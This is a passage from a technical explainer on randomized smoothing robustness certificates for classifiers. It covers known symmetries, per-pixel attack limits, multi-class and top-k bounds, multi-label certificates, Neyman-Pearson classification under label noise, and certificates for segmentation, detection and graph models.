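With σ = 0.5 and an average score of 0.9, the half-space gives a radius of 0.64. If L is 1, the ramp gives 0.74, while the Lipschitz constant alone would give 0.40, because the average has to fall by 0.4. If L is 10, the ramp is so steep that the radius rises only from 0.641 to 0.642. The scores of ordinary image networks can change abruptly, so knowing L mainly helps with networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant.

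### Known symmetries

Sometimes the defender knows that certain changes to an input don't affect the classifier's output. For example, a laser scanner records an object as a point cloud, a list of positions in space, and a classifier for such data can ignore where the object is and which way it faces. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* uses this knowledge in two ways.

The simpler way starts from an ordinary certified ball. If a rotation would bring an altered cloud back into the ball, the answer cannot have changed. The same is true of shifts. Moving each of 100 points by 0.1 in the same direction is an alteration of length 1.0, which may lie far outside the ball. Subtracting the average movement leaves an alteration of length zero, so the answer cannot have changed. For shifts, the paper proves that no better certificate exists given the same information.

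A stronger certificate exists for rotations. It comes from counting all point clouds that are rotations of one another as a single outcome and applying the lemma to those outcomes. The worst-case classifier then compares two likelihoods, each averaged over all rotations, so its boundary is no longer flat.

In one setting with σ = 0.5 and a clean probability of 0.8, this raised the largest certifiable change in an object's scale from 0.40 to 0.73. But the object's size, the Euclidean length of its list of coordinates, was only 0.01, so the noise almost completely hid it. MNIST digits converted to point clouds have an average size of 10.67, and at realistic sizes the advantage practically disappears.

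The simple method is useful in practice. The experiments altered clouds by a random change of length 0.1, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, and used noise with σ = 0.1. The ordinary certificate certified almost no clouds once the rotation reached 2 degrees, because a rotation of that size moves an average digit by about 0.37, which is more than the maximum of 0.32 that 10,000 noisy copies can certify at this noise level. With the known symmetry, the share of certified clouds stayed nearly constant at all angles, and the stronger certificate certified no additional clouds.

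The better certificates have not displaced the ordinary one. The smoothing results on photographs from 2025 and 2026 still rest on the clean probability.

### Attacks on every pixel at once

Many attacks change every pixel slightly instead of changing a few pixels a lot. For these attacks the natural limit is on the largest change to any single value. If a picture has d values and each can change by up to ε, the alteration can have a Euclidean length of ε√d. A certified radius of R therefore covers such attacks only up to

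ε = R/√d

For a 224 by 224 colour picture, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 guarantees the answer only against changes of up to 0.66 of one brightness step in every value.

Larger changes require a lot of noise. The last column below gives the smallest σ that could work with 100,000 copies at 99.9 percent confidence, even if the base classifier returned the same answer on every copy.

| Change allowed in every value | Radius needed | Smallest σ |
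|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 steps | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 steps | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 steps | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The range from black to white has length 1 in these units. The heaviest noise that Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet, σ = 1, already reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 44 percent.

When the defender uses Gaussian noise and knows only p_A, the limit of R/√d per value is exact, so a better conversion from Euclidean length would not raise it. The worst-case half-space can face in any direction, including the one in which every value changes by the same amount. For that half-space, changing every value by slightly more than R/√d changes the answer.

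Other kinds of noise run into the same problem. Ettedgui and colleagues summarise several results from 2020. Blum and colleagues showed that certifying high-dimensional pictures requires noise so strong that the classifier becomes trivial. Kumar and colleagues considered alterations measured by a p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes. For a class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion to

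1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

When p is 2, the norm is Euclidean length and the radius does not shrink. As p increases, the norm approaches the largest change in any one coordinate, and the rate at which the radius shrinks approaches 1/√d. Yang and colleagues extended the result to more distributions.

The barrier is less severe when extra pixels only repeat what the picture already shows. In the averaging construction of Cohen and colleagues, quadrupling the number of values d doubles both √d and the certified radius, so the certified change per value stays the same.

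Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the barrier comes from how defenders calculate certificates, not from smoothing itself. Their approximation theorem supports this in principle, since it holds in any dimension. But it needs exponentially many measurements, which is itself an obstacle for photographs. The theorem also cannot make the smoothed classifier more robust.

Li and colleagues get further with a single extra measurement, under an assumption about the network. Suppose it classifies correctly every noisy copy within a certain distance of the picture, and that this distance includes a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. With their modified noise and a sufficiently large d, the certified radius is then at least

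0.02 σ√d

Dividing by √d gives a guarantee of 0.02σ per value, and this guarantee does not shrink as pictures get larger. With σ = 0.5, it is about 2.5 brightness steps.

This argument needs the modified noise. In high dimensions, ordinary Gaussian noise puts nearly every copy at a distance of about σ√d from the picture. An alteration whose length is a fixed fraction of σ√d would then move almost all the copies outside the safe region, where the network's output could be anything. The modified noise has the same average squared length but puts many copies closer to the picture, and enough of them stay inside the safe region after the alteration.

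Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet network may satisfy the assumption for a considerable share of pictures. Sampling can never confirm this, because even if the network classifies all 50,000 copies in the second measurement correctly, the defender can conclude only that the probability of a correct answer is at least 0.99985. In their simulations, this small uncertainty quickly suppressed the growth with dimension, although more samples restored some of it. In the ImageNet experiment, the highest certified accuracy at radius 2 with any of their training methods was 22.6 percent. A radius of 2 covers a change of only 1.3 brightness steps in every value.

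## More than two classes

So far the certificate has grouped all wrong answers together as "not cat". With ImageNet's thousand classes, though, "cat" can win with far less than half the vote. A defender who treats each wrong class separately can often prove a larger radius, using only the lemma for two hypotheses. Choosing among three or more hypotheses is a different problem, because the lemma no longer gives a single best test. That problem matters to people who train classifiers under limits on particular kinds of mistakes.

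### Keeping "cat" ahead of every rival

Suppose the base classifier answers "cat" on 60 percent of noisy copies and the runner-up class on 10 percent, so the runner-up's probability, p_B, is 0.1. The smoothed classifier changes its answer only if the probability of some other class, say "dog", reaches that of "cat". The lemma limits both how much the probability of "cat" can decrease and how much the probability of "dog" can increase.

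The limit for "cat" is the same as with two classes:

lowest probability of "cat" = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For the rival, let the answer "dog" count as choosing the alternative. The base classifier is then a test of size at most p_B, and the best power at that size is

highest probability of "dog" = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ)

Since Φ is increasing, "cat" stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for the length gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues prove for any number of classes:

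‖δ‖ < (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Among the competing classes, only the runner-up affects the radius, because less likely classes need a larger perturbation to overtake the top class. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

| Length of the alteration | Lowest "cat" | Highest "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.25σ | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.50σ | 0.40 | 0.22 |
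| 0.77σ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.00σ | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The radius is 0.77σ. Merging all the rivals into "not cat" certifies only 0.25σ, because just beyond that length "cat" may lose its majority, even though no single rival can have much more than 15 percent. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.2, merging certifies nothing, while the runner-up formula gives 0.36σ.

Adding up two worst cases is often wasteful, since the classifier that is worst in one respect may be harmless in the other. Here nothing is lost. For a fixed alteration, the likelihood ratio puts all noisy copies in a single order, by how far they lie in the direction of the attack. "Cat" loses most if the base classifier answers "cat" on the copies with the lowest ratios, which in the example are those less than 0.25σ along that direction. "Dog" gains most if the classifier answers "dog" on the copies with the highest ratios, those more than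 1.28σ along. The two regions come from opposite ends of the order and don't overlap as long as p_A + p_B is at most 1. A single classifier can therefore use both and give the strip in between to other classes. (The strip holds 30 percent of the copies, so it takes at least three other classes to keep each of them at or below 10 percent.)

Cohen and colleagues use this classifier to prove that the radius is tight. If a defender's estimated bounds add up to more than 1, replacing p_B with 1 − p_A gives a larger radius.

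The formula also covers discarded votes, like those in *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They behave like one more class, except that this class can never win. For the earlier example, with counted votes of 45 percent for "cat" and 5 percent for "truck", the runner-up formula gives

0.25 · (Φ⁻¹(0.45) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)) = 0.38

which is exactly the length at which an attacker could tie that vote.

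### Why defenders often merge the rivals anyway

Most well-known implementations estimate only the probability of the top class, as *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* points out, and *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) states the certificate for many classes only in its merged form. Cohen and colleagues chose merging because, in their experience, the votes that don't go to the top class usually go to one runner-up instead of spreading over many classes. In that case, merging doesn't reduce the certified radius. If p_A is 0.9 and a single other class has the remaining 0.1, both formulas give 1.28σ. If five other classes have 0.02 each, the runner-up formula gives 1.67σ, while the merged formula still gives 1.28σ.

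Merging also simplifies the statistics, because the defender needs only one confidence bound, on p_A, and can use the whole error probability α for it. A defender who bounds each of c classes separately would usually apply the Bonferroni correction, which allows each bound an error probability of α/c so that the chance of any bound failing is at most α. With a thousand classes and α = 0.001, each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million.

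With a large sample, the correction reduces the radius only slightly. If exactly 60% of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as "cat" and 10% as the runner-up, the correction takes about 0.02σ off the radius of 0.77σ. The reduction is larger when the classifier is nearly certain. If all 100,000 copies agree, bounding every class gives a radius of 3.64σ, while merging the other classes gives 3.81σ.

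In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jia, Cao and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with separate bounds certifying more pictures at small radii and merging certifying more at large ones. They used Cohen and colleagues' published trained networks. At radius 0.5 with σ = 0.5, separate bounds gave a certified accuracy of 45.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 percent on ImageNet, compared with the 43 and 46 percent that Cohen and colleagues had reported with merged rivals. The small difference suggests Cohen and colleagues were right about where the lost votes go, at least for those networks. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) considers the same trade-off for other kinds of noise, and separate bounds did better in most of its experiments.

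*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) notes that separate bounds help most under heavy noise, which spreads the votes over more classes. Its method makes the correction less severe by sorting the classes into buckets. A first sample is used to give the top class and the runner-up their own buckets and put all other classes in a shared one. If the shared bucket has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves classes out of it one by one. A second sample is then used to bound each bucket's probability, and no class can be more probable than its bucket. If "cat" has 60 percent of the votes, four rivals have 10 percent each and the other classes have none, five buckets are enough, and each bound gets α/5 instead of α/1000.

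*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) uses the first sample to test whether one class is clearly the runner-up. If so, it bounds only the probabilities of that class and the top class. Otherwise, it merges all the top class's rivals into one class.

Researchers disagree about how finely the defender has to divide α. Delattre and colleagues argue that Voráček divided it wrongly, and they give a counterexample to splitting it in two. A two-way split can fail if the same sample both picks the top class and bounds its probability, but two bounds seem to be enough when a separate sample picks the top class. The defender gives α/2 to a lower bound for "cat" and α/2 to an upper bound calculated from the largest vote count among the rivals. The true runner-up got at most that many votes, so this upper bound is at least as high as one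 calculated from the runner-up's own count. The runner-up's own bound would be too low with probability at most α/2, so the same limit holds for the bound from the largest count. If all 100,000 copies agree, this method gives 3.79σ, almost as much as merging.

### Staying among the top few

A photo service may show its users the five most likely labels, in which case the right label only has to stay on the list. More generally, suppose the smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the highest probabilities. An attacker can then push "cat" off the list only by making k other labels more probable than "cat".

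Comparing "cat" with one rival at a time gives a valid radius here, but one that is smaller than necessary. Suppose "cat" has probability 0.4 and three rivals have 0.2 each. The runner-up formula gives a radius of 0.29σ for keeping "cat" in first place. It gives the same radius for keeping "cat" in the top three, because the third-strongest rival also has probability 0.2. But pushing "cat" out of the top three is harder, because all three rivals must overtake it at once. Each rival's probability would grow most if the copies at the far end of the order were classified as that rival, and no copy can count for more than one.

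Jia and colleagues therefore bound the rivals as a group. Take the t weakest of the k strongest rivals, and let p_S be their total probability. The lemma limits this total after an alteration of length R, and the weakest member of the group cannot have more than the average. "Cat" stays on the list if, for at least one t from 1 to k,

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ) > (1/t) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_S) + R/σ)

In the example, the group of all three rivals gives a radius of 0.42σ. A perturbation of that length can lower "cat" to 0.25 and raise the three rivals to 0.25 each. For groups of two or more, the equation generally has no explicit solution, but bisection can find the radius to any precision.

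Jia and colleagues also prove that no method can certify more from the same probabilities, provided those probabilities are consistent. The proof is harder than for one rival because it requires dividing the far end of the order among k classes so that all of them overtake "cat" together. Each class gets some copies from the extreme end and some from nearer the middle.

With σ = 0.5, the correct label provably stayed on the list at radius 0.5 for 46.6 percent of ImageNet pictures when the list held one label, 57.8 percent when it held three and 62.8 percent when it held five. Returning the list is a separate task from certifying it, and the paper's procedure for returning it is stricter than necessary. It tests every pair of neighbours in the ranking down to places k and k + 1 and abstains if any test fails, so two labels tied for first place cause an abstention even when both clearly belong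 on the list.

### Several right answers at once

A multi-label classifier returns a set of labels for each picture, such as "keyboard" and "mouse" for a photograph of a desk. An attacker may remove some of the correct labels from this set and leave others. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) certifies how many of the correct labels remain.

The base classifier returns m labels for each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the k labels that appear most often. If fewer than e of those k labels are true, at least k − e + 1 are false. A certificate for at least e true labels therefore has to show that the e-th strongest true label stays ahead of the (k − e + 1)-th strongest false label.

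As with the top-k list, groups give better bounds than single labels. Suppose the base classifier returns one label per copy, with probability 0.4 for each of the true labels "keyboard" and "mouse" and 0.2 for a false label. We want the smoothed classifier, which also returns only one label, to return a true one. Each true label, considered alone, is guaranteed to stay above the false label for perturbations up to 0.29σ. But an attacker has to push both true labels below the false one. Their total probability starts at 0.8, and the more probable of the two always has at least half of the total, so the radius grows to 0.41σ. A perturbation of that length can give all three labels probability one third.

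When the base classifier returns m labels per copy, the probabilities of all labels add up to m and not to 1, so the ordinary calculation doesn't apply to a group directly. The paper solves this with a variant of the lemma for several functions. The version with test functions also suffices. On each noisy copy, count how many of the returned labels belong to the group and divide by m. The result is between 0 and 1, so it is a test function, and the lemma limits how far its average can fall. For a group of u true labels with total probability p_S, the strongest one after an alteration of length R has probability at least

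(m/u) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_S/m) − R/σ)

The experiments used VOC 2007, a collection of photographs containing 20 kinds of object, about 2.5 per picture. With σ = 0.5, one label per noisy copy and three labels in the final output, an average of 66.4 percent of a picture's true labels were guaranteed to remain in the output at radius 0.5. Certifying each label separately with the top-k method gave 51.6 percent. The gain came from the group bounds, since the new method reached only 48.8 percent without them. Letting the base classifier return more labels per copy improved the results on unaltered pictures but made the guarantees fall faster as the radius grew.

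The certificate guarantees how many labels remain on the list, but not which ones. A guarantee that one of two labels remains is of little use if only one of them matters. For example, if a scan shows a harmless cyst and a tumour, the label that remains might be the cyst.

### Choosing among three or more hypotheses

Each of these certificates compares only two distributions, the noisy copies of the original picture and the noisy copies of the altered one, no matter how many classes the base classifier has. A tester who wants to know which of three coins came out of the drawer has to compare three distributions.

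The lemma does not extend in its original form to more than two hypotheses. With two, capping the false-alarm rate leaves only the power to optimise. With three, each hypothesis has its own error rate, the probability of choosing another hypothesis when it is true, and lowering one error rate usually raises another. There may also be no single ranking of outcomes, because the likelihood ratio of the second hypothesis to the first may rank them differently from the ratio of the third to the first.

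Once each error rate has a weight, the best test is the one with the smallest weighted sum of error rates. Let fₖ(x) be the probability of outcome x under hypothesis k, and let ρₖ be the weight on that hypothesis's error rate. Choosing hypothesis k on outcome x removes ρₖfₖ(x) from the weighted sum, so the sum is smallest if the tester always chooses the hypothesis with the largest ρₖfₖ(x). This is the Bayesian rule again, with the weights in place of priors and losses. Different weights can give different tests, and if all the weights are positive, no other test can lower one error rate without raising another.

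Suppose a normal distribution has standard deviation 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. A cutoff halfway between the means gives each hypothesis an error rate of 31 percent, and no test keeps both rates below that. With a third hypothesis of mean 2, the middle hypothesis can be confused with either neighbor, and the lowest error rate a test can achieve for all three at once rises to 42 percent.

### Training a classifier under caps

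Neyman-Pearson classification applies the 1933 idea to classifiers that learn from examples. Missing a malignant tumour is much worse than a false alarm about a benign one, so the developer of a tumour classifier caps the rate of missed malignant tumours and makes the false alarm rate as small as possible. Unlike in the coin example, the two distributions are unknown, so the developer has to estimate them from labelled cases.

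Such a cap is not a robustness certificate. A cap on missed tumours applies to ordinary patients and gives no protection against someone who tampers with a scan. Conversely, a certificate for one scan does not tell a hospital how many tumours the classifier will miss. (The word "certificate" has yet another meaning in Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II*, who use Neyman-Pearson classification to test an optimisation algorithm. Their certificate bounds how far the result is from the best possible and how badly it violates the caps.)

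With more than two classes, the developer can cap several error rates at once. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, state the general problem as minimising the weighted sum Σ ρₖeₖ, where eₖ is the error rate on class k, while keeping eₖ at or below the cap αₖ for each capped class.

Such caps may be impossible to meet. In the example of the three normal distributions, suppose a developer asks for error rates of at most 30, 50 and 30 percent. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, no rule can achieve a weighted average error rate below 42 percent. A rule that met all three caps would have a weighted average of at most 38 percent, so no such rule exists, however much training data the developer collects.

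A single set of weights can prove that caps are impossible but not that they are achievable. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tian and Feng (2025) turned the search over weights into a problem that standard methods solve efficiently and that shows whether the caps are achievable. If they are, the resulting classifier again compares weighted probabilities. Each cap that would otherwise be violated adds weight to its class, so the classifier chooses that class more often.

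Their method assumes that the training labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that about 5 percent of labels in real data sets are wrong, and wrong labels distort the caps. Suppose 10 percent of the training cases labelled malignant are really benign, and the developer caps misses at 5 percent. A perfect classifier would appear to miss 10 percent of the malignant cases. To get the apparent rate down to 5 percent, the classifier has to call at least half of the mislabelled cases malignant. If those cases look like other benign ones, it will also call at least half of all benign cases malignant. Yao and colleagues (2023) had found that ignoring label noise with two classes also made the cap stricter than intended and increased the other error.

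Correcting for this would be easy if the developer knew how often labels are wrong, but that rate cannot be estimated from the data without further assumptions. If a tenth of the cases labelled malignant look benign, those labels may be wrong, or a tenth of malignant tumours may really look benign, and the data would be the same either way.

Zhang and colleagues rule out the second explanation by assuming that the likelihood ratio between any two classes is the exponential of a constant plus a weighted sum of chosen features of the case. Two normal distributions with the same spread have a ratio of this form, such as exp(x − 1/2) in the earlier example, but a 90-to-10 mixture of malignant and benign patterns does not fit it. If no feature is a linear combination of the others, the data then determine both the noise rates and the class distributions. An algorithm estimates them by alternating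 between guessing the true labels and refitting the model.

In simulations and on real data, the resulting classifiers did almost as well as ones built with full knowledge of the true distributions. The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual case. That is a strong assumption in medicine, where doctors presumably mislabel ambiguous scans more often than clear ones.

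## Structured outputs: maps, numbers, graphs and text

The certificates so far all start from a yes-or-no event that happens often, such as the base classifier answering "cat". Many models return more than a single label. A segmentation model labels every pixel, an object detector returns a list of boxes, and a language model writes paragraphs. Suppose a segmentation model labels 1,000 pixels and gets each one right on 99 percent of noisy copies, independently of the others. It gets the whole map right with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A certificate for the event "the whole map is right" has to start from that probability, which is too low to guarantee anything.

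Some outputs rarely repeat, so a vote has no winner. A detector may put the edge of the same car at 412.3 pixels on one noisy copy and 412.7 on the next, and a language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Exact equality is also the wrong goal, since it doesn't matter if a box moves by half a pixel.

But the lemma does not require the event to be "the output equals this one". Take any property that someone can check on a single output. The model followed by the check is a test function, whatever the model returns. The earlier bounds for Gaussian noise then apply. If the property holds with probability p on noisy copies of the original, it holds after an alteration of length ε with a probability between

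Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

A property is therefore guaranteed to hold more than half the time after the alteration only if it holds more than Φ(ε/σ) of the time before. This threshold is 69 percent for an alteration of half a σ, 84 percent for one σ and 98 percent for two. The remaining task is to find a property that holds this often and is still worth guaranteeing.

### Maps: a separate vote for each pixel

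The obvious choice is to define a separate event for each of the 1,000 pixels, namely that the pixel gets its usual label. Each event has probability 0.99, so each pixel's vote is safe against alterations up to 2.33σ. Each certificate covers every alteration up to that length, so all 1,000 votes are safe at once. The smoothed map combines the winners of these votes, so it is safe too, even though the model almost never produces the whole map on any one noisy copy.

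Real maps are less even than this. A few pixels, usually where two objects meet, change their label from copy to copy, and if the certified radius of the map is the smallest radius of any pixel, one such pixel ruins it. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, let the model abstain on those pixels. They choose a threshold τ of at least one half, and the smoothed model labels a pixel only if its top class has a probability above τ. All labelled pixels then share the radius

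σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this is 0.17.

The statistics get harder because every pixel needs its own test of the null hypothesis that its top class has probability at most τ. A street scene of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels needs 2.1 million tests, so an error probability of 0.1 percent per test could produce about 2,000 false certificates. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.1 percent equally among the pixels. With τ = 0.75 and 100 noisy copies, a pixel then needs 98 votes for its class instead of 89. Fischer and colleagues prefer Holm's correction, which tests the pixels from the clearest to the least clear and divides the error probability only among those that remain. Once about 77 percent of the pixels have passed, each remaining pixel needs only 97 votes. Neither correction assumes independent tests, so all pixels can share the same noisy copies.

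A high τ still needs more copies. If the true probability is 0.95, 100 copies will all agree 0.6 percent of the time, which is far too often when there are two million pixels to test. With 500 copies, τ = 0.95 is possible.

The results below are for 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. The undefended model labelled 97 percent of pixels correctly at full size.

| Size at which the model sees the picture | σ | τ | Radius | Correct and certified | Abstained |
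|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% |
| Quarter | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% |

Shrinking the noisy image before segmenting it helps a lot when the noise is heavy because, as Fischer and colleagues explain, resizing removes some of the noise. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, the certified share was 55 percent, while the undefended model was 77 percent correct.

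These percentages are high, but the radius is small. An alteration of length 0.17 could change one colour value by 43 brightness steps, but if it is spread evenly over a full-size street scene, it changes each value by less than a fiftieth of a step. Certifying one full-size picture also took 93 seconds, compared with half a second for an ordinary segmentation.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than the paper's theorem, in which the thresholded model returns the same output for a certified pixel everywhere within the radius. Suppose a pixel's class has a probability of 0.80, which passes a threshold of 0.75. An alteration of 0.6σ can lower the probability to 0.60. The class still wins the vote, but the model abstains because 0.60 is below the threshold. So an attacker cannot give a certified pixel a different class, but may be able to make the model abstain on it. This could be a serious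 problem if a car's vision model abstains on a pedestrian. Ruling out abstentions over the whole radius would require an original probability of at least 0.91. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates the guarantee in the stronger form.

### Numbers: the median instead of the average

When a model returns a number, the natural way to combine its outputs on noisy copies is to average them, but as with confidence scores, the average alone gives a weak certificate. Suppose a detector puts the left edge of a box at 500 on every noisy copy of a picture 1,000 pixels wide. A defender who knows only the average can certify only that it will stay between 309 and 691 after an alteration of half a σ.

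Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. The event for the lemma is "the output is at most t". Take t to be the 69th percentile of the outputs on noisy copies of the original. The event then has a probability of at least 0.69, and after an alteration of half a σ it still has a probability of at least one half, so the new median is at most t. The same argument from the other side shows that the new median is at least the 31st percentile. In general the median stays between the percentiles

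Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

of the original outputs. If the left edge varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, in a bell-shaped distribution, an alteration of half a σ moves its median by at most 2 pixels.

The median does not require a bounded output, and a few extreme outputs hardly affect it. The level-by-level method for confidence scores, described earlier, would also narrow the range for the average, but the defender would still have to allow for extreme outputs that are too rare to appear in the sample and that an attack could make more common.

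An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with four coordinates and a class label. Chiang and colleagues smooth each of these five entries separately. They treat the label as a number and certify it only if its upper and lower limits are equal. This method requires the boxes to come in the same order on every noisy copy of the picture. If a dog appears on some copies and not on others, every box listed after the dog moves down one place, and the median is taken over values from different objects. They therefore sort the boxes by location and keep separate lists for each class and for each of nine regions of the picture, so that a dog detected on only some copies doesn't change the positions of cars in their lists.

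They tested this on 5,000 photographs, with alterations up to 0.36 and σ = 0.25. A box counted as certifiably correct if even the worst box within its certified limits overlapped the true one by more than half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score is average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there.

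| Detector (YOLOv3) | Average precision | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.7% | none |
| Smoothed, with all the steps above and a denoiser | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| The same without the denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| The same with the denoiser but a single list of boxes | 21.5% | 1.2% |

Chiang and colleagues say that 4 percent is far below what real applications require. They suspect that the true robustness is much higher, because an attack within the certified distance lowered the share of objects found by only 1.1 percent. The attack estimated its direction from only five noisy copies at each step, so a stronger one might do more damage. But the certificate is clearly demanding. An alteration of 0.36 is 1.44σ, so the limits for each coordinate are the 7th and 93rd percentiles, and with 2,000 copies and the confidence they chose, the sample percentiles must be even further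 apart. A box is therefore lost if the detector misses the object on one noisy copy in ten.

### Outputs with a distance

A distance can be defined between some outputs that are neither single numbers nor collections of labels. For two boxes, it can be 1 minus their overlap. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires little more than a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one output to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The smoothed model runs the base model on noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

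The event for the lemma is "the output lies within R of the centre". The proof then takes four steps.

1. Choose R so large that the ball around the original centre contains more than Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs on noisy copies of the original.
2. By the lemma, this ball still contains more than half of the outputs after any alteration of length ε.
3. The smoothed output for the altered input is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the new outputs. The radius of that ball is therefore at most R.
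4. The two balls contain more than 100 percent of the new outputs between them, so they have at least one output in common. Each centre lies within R of it, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too much computation, so in practice the procedure returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee to 3R. For an image generator, Kumar and Goldstein measured the perceptual difference between two pictures with sums of squares. These satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, which weakened the guarantee to 10R.

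In the main experiment, the base model drew a box around the face in a photograph. Across 50 photographs, the median guaranteed overlap between the boxes for the altered and original photographs was at least 80 percent. This held for alterations of length 2σ, up to a length of 0.5. The overlap is measured against the model's own box for the original photograph, which may miss the face.

An alteration of 2σ is close to the largest the procedure can handle with these settings. The ball must contain more than 98 percent of the outputs, and after the allowance for sampling error, R is about the fifth largest of 10,000 measured distances. Slightly beyond 2σ, the required share with that allowance exceeds 100 percent and the procedure fails.

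Center smoothing also works for segmentation maps, with the number of differing pixels as the distance. Kumar and Goldstein present it as a way to avoid the ambiguous pixels that come from certifying a large picture pixel by pixel, but its guarantee can be much weaker. In the example of the 1,000 pixels, a noisy copy usually has about ten errors, and 84 percent of copies have at most 13. For an alteration of one σ, center smoothing therefore guarantees only that at most 26 pixels will change, even with an exact centre, while voting on each pixel separately guarantees that none will. Center smoothing is more useful when the output has no parts that stay recognisable from copy to copy.

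### Graphs: one attack against many outputs

A count of separately certified pixels has to allow for an attacker who alters the picture differently for each pixel, although a real attacker has to choose one altered picture for all of them. Restricting the attacker to one picture often doesn't change the count. If every certificate is a ball around the same input, a single alteration of length ε exceeds every certified radius below ε. The restriction improves the count only when different outputs depend on different parts of the input.

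In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. A classifier assigns a topic to each paper. A graph neural network with two layers bases a node's label only on the features of nodes at most two links away. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) use this to bound how many labels a single attack can change.

Suppose ten nodes have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and each node's certificate covers up to four changed features in its neighbourhood. An attacker may change 12 features in the whole graph. If we check each node separately, we can't certify any of them, because the attacker could make all 12 changes in that node's neighbourhood. But the attacker needs at least five changes in a node's neighbourhood to change its label, so 12 changes can affect at most two labels, and at least eight are safe.

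Real neighbourhoods overlap, so finding the worst attack becomes an optimisation problem. Let cₙ be the smallest number of changes that node n's own certificate does not cover, and let tₙ be 1 if the attack breaks that certificate and 0 otherwise. With r changes in total, the attacker maximises

Σ tₙ, subject to (changes in the neighbourhood of n) ≥ cₙ tₙ for every node

The remaining nodes are certified. Like the knapsack problems, this problem is slow to solve when every tₙ must be 0 or 1 and fast when fractions are allowed. Allowing fractions can only help the attacker, so the answer is still a valid guarantee. In the example, the attacker can then break 2.4 certificates, which leaves 7.6. The number of safe labels is a whole number, so it is still at least eight.

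On the Citeseer citation graph, which has 2,110 nodes, the average certified number of deleted features rose from 7 to 352, and the calculation took 0.3 seconds. That average weights each budget by the share of nodes certified at it, so a few nodes that remain certified at very large budgets raise it a lot. A result from Cora-ML, another citation graph, is easier to interpret. At least half of its nodes were certified for up to 6 deletions when counted separately and for up to 39 when counted together.

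A collective certificate does not make any individual node safer. An attacker who targets one node can still make every change in its neighbourhood, and then only that node's own certificate applies. The collective certificate is relevant when an attacker wants to do as much damage as possible across the graph. Its benefit disappears if attackers can add links, because a new link can bring any node into any neighbourhood.

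Many models are local only in a looser sense. A segmentation model may use the whole picture for every pixel but rely mainly on what is nearby. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, smooth each region of the output with different noise, weak on the nearby part of the picture and strong on the distant part. If value i of the picture changes by δᵢ and has noise of standard deviation σᵢ, the label stays the same as long as

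Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))²

A change in the distant part therefore counts for less.

Suppose a picture has one label for its left half and one for its right half. Each label gets noise of 0.25 on its own half and 1 on the other, and each has a p_A of 0.9. An alteration of length 0.32 to the left half alone can break the left label's certificate. Breaking both certificates takes a length of 0.44, because the attacker has to divide the alteration between the halves. With noise of 0.25 everywhere, both would fail at 0.32. The gain depends on the model staying accurate under strong noise in the distant part. The paper reports higher accuracy and stronger certificates than earlier methods for both segmentation and graphs.

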